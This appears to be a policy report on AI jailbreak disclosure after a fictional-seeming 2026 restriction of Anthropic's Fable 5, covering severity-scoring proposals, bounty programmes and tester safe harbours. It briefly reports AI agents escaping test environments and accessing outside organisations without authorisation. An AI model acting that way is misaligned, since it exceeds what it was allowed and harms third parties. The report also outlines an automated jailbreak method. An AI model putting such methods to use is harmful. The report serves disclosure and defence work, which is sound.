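- **Information:** Anthropic will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and give them its new safeguards to test. It will also share its reports on threats before publishing them and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
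- **Research:** The company will assign teams and computing power to joint work with the government.
- **Standards:** It will work with officials and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of this continued existing work, since Anthropic had been cooperating with the government on testing for nearly two years. The duty to report significant jailbreaks mattered more for disclosure, because researchers who tell Anthropic about a serious weakness can now expect the government to hear about it, even if they do not contact officials.

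The Commerce Department can reimpose the licence requirement if "circumstances change" or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments, according to the letter quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The law firm notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are not public.

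### What the new classifier achieved

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic did not say how many variations of the technique it had tried. This matters because an attacker would change the wording until something worked, although repeated attempts would also give Anthropic more chances to detect the attack through monitoring.

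The 99% figure applies only to this technique. Even a perfect score would not show whether the fix blocks other ways of describing forbidden work, which would need separate tests. For the tasks in Amazon's report, the fix mostly changed which model answers, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The fix would bring a larger benefit if the technique also worked on harder tasks, but the published results do not establish this.

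According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, that is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had failed badly enough to need an emergency order. But the wording comes from Anthropic, and strong safeguards can still have a gap. A public version of CAISI's findings would help show whether the June decision was sound.

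The fix also blocked harmless coding requests. In June Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Given the 99% figure, her claim that it couldn't be fixed was too strong, but she was right about the effect on defenders.

In July she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the organisations most in need of help would suffer most, because they would get a weaker model when the classifier wrongly blocked their work, and most would never qualify for Mythos 5. She also thought every American developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive filters to avoid a similar order, while attackers could use open-weight or foreign models.

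Her argument about who bears the burden is convincing, but she did not measure how large it was. Her evidence was Anthropic's admission and its description of an early classifier prototype that refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's announcement gave no rate of wrongly stopped requests for the new classifier. If it wrongly stops one extra coding request in 1,000, a team that sends 5,000 a day would have five more sent to the weaker model. At one in 20, the team would have 250 more, and many programmers would probably stop using Fable 5 for security work.

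Researchers could measure the effect of the June change by running the same harmless coding tasks through the old and new classifiers and counting the extra refusals. The overall rates that Anthropic and outside testers reported for Fable 5 cannot isolate this effect, because they also include biology, chemistry and the large safety margin the model already had. Anthropic promised to reduce false alarms, but it still warns users of Fable 5.2 to expect frequent switching in routine security work.

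## July 2026: attempts to score how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026 about how serious Amazon's finding was, and they had no common measure of severity. Officials had restricted Fable 5 because of a narrow jailbreak, while a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 had not interrupted that model's sales. They may have had good reasons for the difference, but without a published standard, developers could not predict how officials would respond to the next jailbreak.

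Developers also lacked an agreed way to decide what to fix first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers respond unevenly even to FAR.AI, which Gleave leads and which tests models for many of them before release. The developers listen, but they dispute how severe its findings are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it said the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). It was working on a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

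Developers have to judge how serious jailbreaks are because they cannot prevent all of them. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof does not show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm each could do.

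### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable 5 returned. The scale covers only hacking, so a jailbreak that gets help with a biological weapon has no CJS score. The five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

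Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences (4 points) |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability (0 points) | Many targets or types of attack |
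| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (0 points) | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) |

Reviewers look first at capability gain. If it is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise they add the four scores, and the total determines an initial level. They can raise that level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a weakness that nobody can fix soon, a finding that becomes more dangerous when combined with another, and a single output severe enough to require a response.

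Capability gain depends on the quality of the model's answers. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, an attacker still needs the expertise to pick out those two, so the score is lower than if the model had listed only the real ones.

Anthropic also separates expertise in hacking, which matters for capability gain, from expertise in using language models, which matters for ease of weaponization. A jailbreak could require great skill with language models yet help even an experienced hacker, or it could work for anyone but give only beginners' advice.

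### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, and the score depends on whether the model finds it before anyone else or long afterwards. In the examples below, each axis runs from 0 to 4, and a total of 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 16 critical. These ranges are invented, as are the scores, except where they follow the fixed values in the table.

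In December 2021 the jailbreak gets 4 points for capability gain. If the technique finds only this one flaw, it gets 0 for breadth. Suppose it gets 3 for ease of weaponization, and 0 for discoverability because a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. The total is 7, or medium. That is low for a severe flaw in software used worldwide, and reviewers could raise it. Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as an example of an output that justifies a higher level.

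Today the capability gain is 0, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without the rule that ends scoring when the capability gain is 0, a technique that had since become public would get 0 + 0 + 3 + 4 = 7, the same total as in 2021.

Attackers can still use Log4Shell against machines that nobody has patched, but they don't need a jailbreak to do it.

### Scoring the Amazon report

Anthropic says weaker models produced the same results as those in the Amazon report. A reviewer who accepted that comparison would rate the report CJS-0 without considering the other three axes.

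If there was a small capability gain, perhaps because Fable 5 needed fewer attempts than the weaker models, breadth would be above zero, since the researchers had tested several programs. Ease of weaponization is harder to score. The prompt was simple, only asking for repairs instead of a review, but the researchers then did several steps by hand. Anthropic describes this axis both as the effort needed to produce a working attack and as skill in using language models, and the two descriptions suggest different scores here.

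| Version of the facts | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's account | 0 | – | – | – | – | CJS-0 |
| Small gain, much work by hand | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | CJS-1 |
| Small gain, little work by hand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | CJS-2 |
| Officials' claim that it unlocked all the model's hacking abilities | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 11 | CJS-3 |

The scale would not have settled the June dispute, because a jailbreak's level depends mainly on facts the two sides disagreed about. It could have helped them see that they had no measurement of capability gain on harder tasks.

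Discoverability is 0 in these examples because Amazon shared its report privately. But Amazon's researchers had found the technique within two days, and Anthropic gives the full score to techniques that are very easy to find. The draft does not explain how to score a technique that is both confidential and easy to find. The full score would raise each total in the table by 4 points and each level by one, except under Anthropic's version of events, where the scoring has already stopped.

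### How publication changes the score

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponization. If the researcher tells only the developer, it scores 0 for discoverability and the total is 7, or medium. If the researcher then posts the exact prompt, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 11, or high. Posting only a general description of the technique might add just one point, which would leave the rating at medium.

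This expresses the usual argument for coordinated disclosure in numbers. If the developer successfully fixes the weakness before publication, the prompt no longer helps anyone attack through that model, and a reviewer could reasonably score the capability gain as 0. But Anthropic's breadth axis counts targets and tasks, not affected models, so it would not account for a prompt that still works on other models, like the two in CERT/CC's 2025 notice. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a framework from 0din.ai, is meant to score jailbreaks across models as well as topics.

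Giving confidential findings a low score could also slow repairs. A developer that works through reports in order of severity would leave many confidential ones until last, and a frustrated researcher could move a report up the list by publishing it. Researchers posted flaws to Bugtraq in the 1990s for much the same reason.

A discoverability score of 0 also assumes that others will not find the technique soon, which may be wrong. In 2024, a second group published nearly the same model-stealing attack within days of Carlini's team. It would be safer to base the score on how long the technique took to find, and to treat the reporter's silence as temporary protection.

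### The CNAS proposal

CNAS had published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes, but no points or levels. Its axes overlap with Anthropic's as follows.

| What reviewers assess | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| The danger of what the jailbreak provides | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| The range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long agentic task | No separate axis | Depth |
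| The effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer leaves the attacker to do the rest of the work, while one that lasts through a long agentic task could let the model carry out much of an attack. UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which also worked on agentic tasks, would rank high on both depth and universality. Amazon's technique would rank lower on universality, and the public accounts do not show how it would rank on depth.

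CNAS's universality axis also covers jailbreaks that work across several subjects, such as hacking and biological weapons. Anthropic's draft would score only the hacking.

The larger difference is in who does the grading. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process with these steps:

1. Receive reports of new jailbreaks.
2. Reproduce the attack and try variations of it.
3. Test it on other developers' models.
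4. Assess its severity on the four axes.
5. Share the results within the government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the danger.

Officials would then match their response to the jailbreak's severity. The options would range from a patch for that jailbreak to broader changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, in the worst cases, an end to public access. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. In June the government had gone almost directly to the most severe option.

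Reproducing an attack and its variations could take days or weeks, much longer than officials took in June, so they would need a temporary measure for urgent cases. CNAS does not propose one. A basic comparison can be quick, though. Anthropic had checked Amazon's results against other models by the night the order arrived.

The NSA has the skill to judge a hacking technique, but it also collects software flaws for its own operations and might prefer to keep some jailbreaks secret. Outside researchers may be reluctant to send findings to an agency that would also help decide when they could publish.

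CNAS also recommends monthly meetings between the two agencies and developers, because the balance between attack and defence can shift quickly. Its example is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that UK AISI developed in February 2026. When a model refuses every harmful prompt, an attacker cannot tell which changes would help. The method therefore adds random distortions to a batch of prompts until some get through. It keeps changes to the attack text that raise the share getting through, then gradually removes the distortions. By the end, the attack text works across the batch of undistorted prompts, and often on other prompts too.

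A program like this might need much less time to find a technique that once took specialists months, and so scored 0 for discoverability. Reviewers would need to update old scores as attack methods improved.

### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Both proposals resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) divides its measures into four groups. The Base group covers qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. The Threat and Environmental groups cover circumstances that change, and a Supplemental group adds further information.

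Many organisations use only the CVSS Base score. Resilient Cyber calls this a measure of theoretical severity, because it leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The newsletter cites research finding that CVSS severity alone is no better a guide to risk than choosing flaws at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

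Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can address the same amount of risk with one-eighth of the repair work.

Anthropic's scale avoids one weakness of a CVSS Base score, because capability gain depends on the tools available at the time of the assessment. But like the Base score, it doesn't account for where people use the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The jailbreak could still receive the same CJS score in both cases.

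The scale also does not predict whether attackers will use a jailbreak. Developers could help predict this for models on their own servers, because their records show attempts to use known techniques.

### Problems with the scores

#### Choosing the comparison

Scoring ends if a jailbreak gives an attacker no gain over the comparison tools, so whoever chooses those tools has great power over the result. Anthropic's list includes scanners, public exploit frameworks, similar resources and weaker AI models. It is less clear whether reviewers should assume that attackers can jailbreak those models too.

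If reviewers compare Fable 5 with a jailbroken GPT-5.5, poor safeguards on OpenAI's model would lower the score of a jailbreak of Anthropic's. If they leave GPT-5.5's safeguards on, they may credit the Fable 5 jailbreak with help that a determined attacker could get elsewhere. Open-weight models are simpler to compare against because users can remove their safeguards. UK AISI estimates that these models trail the best closed ones by only months, so many jailbreaks could fall to CJS-0 within a year even if nobody fixed them.

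A list of comparison tools, published in advance and updated on fixed dates, would stop either side from choosing the tools after seeing the finding. Reviewers would also need an agreed set of tasks harder than the ones in Amazon's report.

#### Companies grading their own models

A developer has a commercial reason to give jailbreaks of its own model low scores. The rule against lowering the initial level offers limited protection, because a reviewer can reach a lower level by scoring the axes lower. With the invented ranges above, taking one point off each axis lowers the total by four points, which moves the jailbreak down a full level.

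Resilient Cyber recommends that an independent organisation maintain the scale. It favours OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that covers jailbreaks and other problems such as data poisoning. The article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA are founding members of that project. Moving the scale to OWASP would therefore reduce Anthropic's control but would not remove AI developers' influence.

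Government graders have interests too, since officials who have already restricted a model may want a high score to justify their decision. If a developer and an outside body scored each jailbreak separately and published both results, readers could at least see where they disagreed.

#### Adding unlike quantities

Adding the four scores can produce strange results. On the invented ranges, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 and full scores on the other axes totals 13 and is rated critical. One with a capability gain of 4 and zeros elsewhere totals 4 and is rated low, even though its output could have severe consequences.

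Anthropic has a possible defence, because it describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit. If risk is roughly the product of the four factors, then adding their logarithms is the correct way to combine them:

log(risk) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

This also explains why zero capability gain needs a special rule. The logarithm of zero is not a finite number, so no points on the other axes could make up for it. A zero for breadth is different because the technique still works on one vulnerability.

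For this to hold, each point on every axis has to multiply the risk by about the same amount. If one point multiplies it by 1.5, four points multiply it by about five, which fits Anthropic's description of each level as several times more serious than the last. On that assumption, publishing a confidential technique would make it about five times as dangerous. But the growth in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras measured after disclosure varied far too widely for a fixed number of points to represent, so assessors will probably often need to raise a level by judgement.

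#### Testing that is itself dangerous

To show that a jailbreak deserves 4 points for capability gain, testers may have to make the model do something severe that other tools cannot, such as write a working exploit for an unpatched flaw. They would then have to keep the exploit secure and report the flaw. Publishing their evidence would help attackers, but outsiders who can't see it have to trust the score.

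The test can also go wrong. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79* that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

Testers can reduce the danger by planting new flaws in private copies of software, as Amazon's researchers did, because exploits for those flaws don't work on real systems. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so testers would also need to check the model on difficult, already patched flaws that were not in its training data.

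Discoverability is easier to measure safely. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. A cost in dollars is easier to check and compare than a judgement that a technique is "easy to find", though it does not show how much a successful attacker gains.

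### What became of the draft

In late November 2026 Anthropic was still calling the scale an early draft and asking for comments. Researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme on the reporting site HackerOne, but Anthropic does not appear to have published CJS scores for real reports. No government appears to have adopted the scale or cited a CJS score in a decision.

A second industry proposal followed in the autumn. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, but that does not prove the Forum adopted Anthropic's draft.

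In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models' capabilities but decided not to publish it, Hiscott and colleagues reported. Developers and researchers outside the process therefore cannot check whether it includes a way to grade jailbreaks, or what grade would lead officials to act.

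## Disclosure rules for researchers and AI companies

Fifteen months before the June order, 34 researchers warned that people who found weaknesses in AI models often did not know whom to tell and could face legal trouble for looking. By December 2026, reporting weaknesses had become somewhat easier, but each AI company still set its own terms.

### The March 2025 proposal

In March 2025, a group of researchers that included specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy published a paper warning about problems in how AI flaws are reported and proposing remedies. Longpre and Appel summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Many people who found a flaw never reported it, and others told only one developer when other developers' models had the same flaw. The paper defines "flaw" broadly, to include bad mental health advice as well as jailbreaks.

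Its first remedy was a standard report. Whoever found the flaw would identify the system, give the time of each test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violated. For flaws in a model's answers, they would also report how often the bad answer appeared. Suppose a tester tries a jailbreak 200 times on one version of a chatbot and it works 14 times. The developer would learn much more from the 7% success rate than from a screenshot of one success.

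The group also wanted legal protection for testers. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a tester who sends hundreds of prompts from a script could be breaking those terms. Longpre and Appel asked developers to promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a tester had broken published rules. They also wanted developers to accept anonymous reports and to extend their bug bounties for security flaws to cover safety flaws too.

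Finally, the paper proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive each report and pass it to every affected company. CERT/CC did much the same for the two jailbreaks in its April 2025 notice.

Such a centre has its own risks. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that when several systems share a flaw, reporting it before it is fixed can be more dangerous, and each company that hears about the flaw could leak it. The centre would also have to decide how long to wait for the slowest company.

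### What FLARE-AI found and built

Some of the same researchers built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, and presented it in June 2026. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The table compares six of those systems with FLARE-AI.

| System | What people can report | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure allowed | Fields on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
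| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 9–20 |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 7 |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | No | No | 12–15 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |
| CISA | Security incidents | No | No | 28–45 |
| FLARE-AI | All of these | Yes | Left to the finder | 17–30 |

Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers who spoke to the team had not known that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The team found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw.

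Organisations that receive reports said they needed to know whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, because this affects which reports they handle first. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about this.

People who report flaws wanted short forms, while the developers who read the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. As a compromise, the FLARE-AI form requires six fields and leaves the rest optional. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Later questions depend on the answers.

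If the flaw involves such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities and the report ends there. Possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime, but only one of the 12 existing systems offered guidance on this.

For other flaws, FLARE-AI produces a file in a standard format that a recipient's software can read. The finder can download the file and send it privately, or have the tool send it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. By default the tool keeps no copy, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed jailbreaks that would attract attackers.

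FLARE-AI removes much of the work of reporting one flaw to several companies. It does not require the companies to reply, and it does not set a publication date or protect the finder from a lawsuit. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and its developers used their complaints to improve the form. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

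### Transluce's policy

FLARE-AI leaves the timing of publication to the finder, but some professional evaluators have begun to commit in advance to rules on timing. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent, third-party evaluations of AI. According to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, requirement 5.4 of AEF-1 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. As described there, the requirement would let two evaluators set quite different deadlines, but a developer would know each one's rules beforehand.

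Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, issued its policy on 27 August 2026. It treats a finding as a security vulnerability if the finding is reproducible and meets three conditions:

- People widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable, and the problem is clearly defined.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and would gain meaningful uplift from it.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

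Transluce generally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities first and publishes within 60 days of that notice, compared with the customary 90 days in software security. It will wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

Most problems with a model's behaviour fall into another category, behavioural flaws, which includes flattery, manipulation and hate speech. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice before publishing. It can publish at once if, for example, the developer is unlikely to fix the flaw soon and the public would benefit from knowing. A report that a chatbot encourages users' delusions could help people choose a safer product and would be of little use to criminals.

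The universal jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 would almost certainly have counted as a security vulnerability, because Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example. Amazon's technique for Fable 5 is a harder case. It concerned hacking, which Transluce also names, and Anthropic was able to train a classifier against it. But Anthropic denied that the technique gave attackers meaningful help, and Katie Moussouris did not consider the behaviour undesirable. An evaluator who agreed with either of them could have published without warning Anthropic.

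The 60-day rule applies only when a fix is feasible, so it doesn't cover a dangerous weakness that nobody can repair. This makes some sense, since waiting is pointless if no fix is coming. But publication could still help attackers, so Transluce allows itself to withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models.

Transluce may also hold back some of its attack prompts from the developer. If a developer trained a filter on every prompt in a report, repeating the test would produce a perfect score even if slightly different prompts still worked. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier would be more informative if an outside tester had tried variations that Anthropic had not seen.

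Transluce may also decline to notify a company that retaliates against researchers or lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, which gives companies a reason to adopt such a policy. A developer that grants Transluce special access may require a confidentiality agreement, and Transluce accepts that such an agreement can override its usual practice. Transluce's own policy has no step for notifying a government.

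### What AI companies accept and pay for

In August 2024 Anthropic already ran an invitation-only programme for safety problems in its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was slightly wrong to report that month that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbots' answers. Anthropic was now offering up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet deployed. It raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and later to $35,000.

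Anthropic now has several channels, and a finder has to know which one fits.

| Anthropic channel | In scope | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty on HackerOne | Flaws in infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks | Yes | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Model safety bounty, by application | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
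| Open web form | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | None mentioned | No terms given |
| Fable 5 programme on HackerOne | Possible hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None mentioned in the announcement | No terms in the announcement |

Anthropic asks people to email other jailbreak reports, but its public bounty rules, dated May 2026, give a different address from its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Longpre and colleagues had noticed this kind of duplication at several developers and thought it was one reason people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

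The Fable 5 programme fills a gap, because none of Anthropic's paid programmes would have covered Amazon's finding. The public bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the model safety bounty covers biology. Anthropic opened the programme to security researchers when Fable 5 returned in July. Its announcement explains how the company might score a report's severity, but researchers deciding whether to spend weeks on a test would also want to know what they could earn and when they could publish.

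The two paid programmes treat publication differently. For the public bounty, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for giving its written confirmation. It also promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

Members of Anthropic's model safety bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the terms in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, they may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but may not reveal a jailbreak outside it without permission, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Taken literally, these terms would stop a member from warning OpenAI that the same prompt works on its model, or from telling a government about the jailbreak.

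Secrecy is easier to justify for biological weapons than for most subjects, because a working prompt could help someone cause enormous harm, and members also see the test questions and details of the classifiers. But these risks are a poor reason to permanently ban members from discussing repaired flaws in general terms. Allowing them to publish a fixed period after each repair, with the dangerous details removed, would let other developers learn from the finding.

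Google and OpenAI sort reports of AI flaws differently. Longpre and colleagues report that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme, and directs reports of forbidden content elsewhere. OpenAI has separate forms for content and vulnerabilities, though some flaws could fit either. Researchers can also use independent bounty programmes such as Mozilla's 0DIN, which accepts reports about any company's model.

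### The legal position of testers

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban researchers who test in good faith. Anthropic's public bounty offers a narrower one. The company promises not to take legal action over research and disclosure that follow its rules, but it does not promise to leave the researcher's account open. Its promise also cannot bind prosecutors, and the executive order of 2 June did not protect good-faith testers from prosecution.

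Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether a tester has made a good-faith effort. It says it will generally presume good faith if the tester follows the rules, so the clause may rarely matter. Longpre and Appel's version still gives testers more security, because a company would need evidence of a violation before withdrawing its protection.

The safe harbour covers research that complies with the bounty's rules, but those rules put jailbreaks out of scope. Researchers who probe Fable 5's safeguards therefore cannot be sure that the safe harbour covers them and would need to rely on the terms of another programme.

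The rules also fit jailbreaks badly. They allow researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists. That is sensible for a flaw that exposes a customer database, where retrieving one record is enough proof. But a tester who stops at the first forbidden answer from a jailbreak cannot show whether the technique unlocks anything dangerous, which was the main question in dispute in June.

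Other researchers use AI models to test other people's systems, usually with the owner's permission. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) looked for protections for this work in ten bills from seven US states. Four had become law by August, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None contained a safe harbour for security research that uses AI. The bills regulate large AI developers, so they also created no new offences for researchers.

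Disclose.io, an advocacy project for security researchers, expects the bills to harm researchers indirectly. The bills require developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, which gives developers another reason to refuse requests that might come from attackers. Disclose.io acknowledges that this is its own inference and that the bills don't require such refusals.

How far the inference holds depends partly on each bill's wording. Michigan's bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which does not distinguish a criminal from a tester hired by the system's owner. California's law covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This excludes attacks in which a person directs each step, but could include an automated scan that the owner has approved. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as involving access without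 authorisation, so it excludes authorised tests.

Disclose.io considers Connecticut's wording the best of the ten, though it does not create a safe harbour. Developers don't have to plan for authorised tests as a risk, but they can still treat those tests as misuse.

The bills also set very high thresholds. Michigan's applies to risks of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorised test comes close to that level of harm. But Disclose.io argues that developers restrict the abilities that could in theory lead to such a disaster, and that ordinary testers need those same abilities.

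Anthropic's block on high-risk security work in Fable 5 covers penetration testing and bug bounties, but it is hard to blame the laws for this. Anthropic gave a practical reason for the block, not a legal one, and AI companies were refusing hacking requests before legislators drafted these bills. A law requiring developers to give verified testers a way to get past such blocks would help more than a better definition of cyberattack.

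Some rules require companies to report problems, but mainly after harm has occurred. The state bills generally require developers to report incidents. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if the incident affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies would not normally have to report a jailbreak that nobody has used in an attack.

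### What the June order did to incentives

Before June 2026, someone who reported a jailbreak could expect a fix, a payment or a dispute over its severity. Amazon's report showed that every customer could also lose access to a product within about a day of officials learning about a finding. That could change how people who find jailbreaks, their employers and the companies that receive reports behave, but there is far more speculation about this than evidence.

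A researcher who finds a weakness in a model may want it fixed without the model being withdrawn. Security staff who depend on the model, for example, would lose a tool. Researchers might therefore keep quiet, or report only to a developer that seemed unlikely to tell the government. That second option is harder with Anthropic, which has agreed to inform officials about significant jailbreaks.

A competitor, by contrast, can gain from reporting a weakness. In *Alexa, Cancel the Future*, a commentary on the affair, exploringchatgpt wrote, "Once a red-team report can shut down a rival's launch, the incentives warp." (A red team tests a system by attacking it.) The danger of abuse is greatest when several models have the same weakness, because the finder can choose which one to name. Critics of the June order thought that other leading models shared the weakness Amazon had reported, yet the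 order named only Anthropic's.

Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, so it is a poor example of a competitor seeking an advantage. There is no public evidence that anyone has reported a jailbreak to get a rival's model banned.

A developer may prefer not to know about its models' weaknesses if officials might act on any serious finding. Suppose, for illustration, that each outside team has a 10% chance of finding a serious jailbreak in a model, independently of the others. The developer's chance of receiving at least one such report rises from 19% if it invites two teams to 88% if it invites 20 to test the same model. If governments respond to findings without considering how hard people looked, they penalise more careful developers.

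Silence is also risky because it works only if everyone who finds the weakness stays silent. 0DIN claims it already had 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5 when Amazon's became news. 0DIN runs a bounty business and benefits when models look vulnerable, but even if only a few of the 11 worked well, Anthropic could not have kept the subject quiet by ignoring one report. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on sale after disclosing a universal jailbreak of it, but GPT-5.5 was also less capable than Fable 5, so this one case cannot show that openness protected the company.

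Two AI companies disclosed security incidents involving their own models within weeks of the order, which is the best evidence against a general move away from disclosure. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment through an unknown flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during hacking evaluations. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

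Both companies made those damaging disclosures when they had recent reason to fear the government's reaction. But the incidents affected outside organisations, which made them harder to conceal than a jailbreak known only to a developer and one researcher. The disclosures therefore provide little evidence of how companies treat private reports.

Evidence is stronger that developers have changed how they deal with the government. One person familiar with the June events told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not cross the White House. Recorded Future's *The Shift* predicted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would keep coordinating closely with officials to avoid surprise export controls. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and Anthropic's commitments on early access are consistent with this change. Neither shows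 whether outside researchers have become less willing to report weaknesses.

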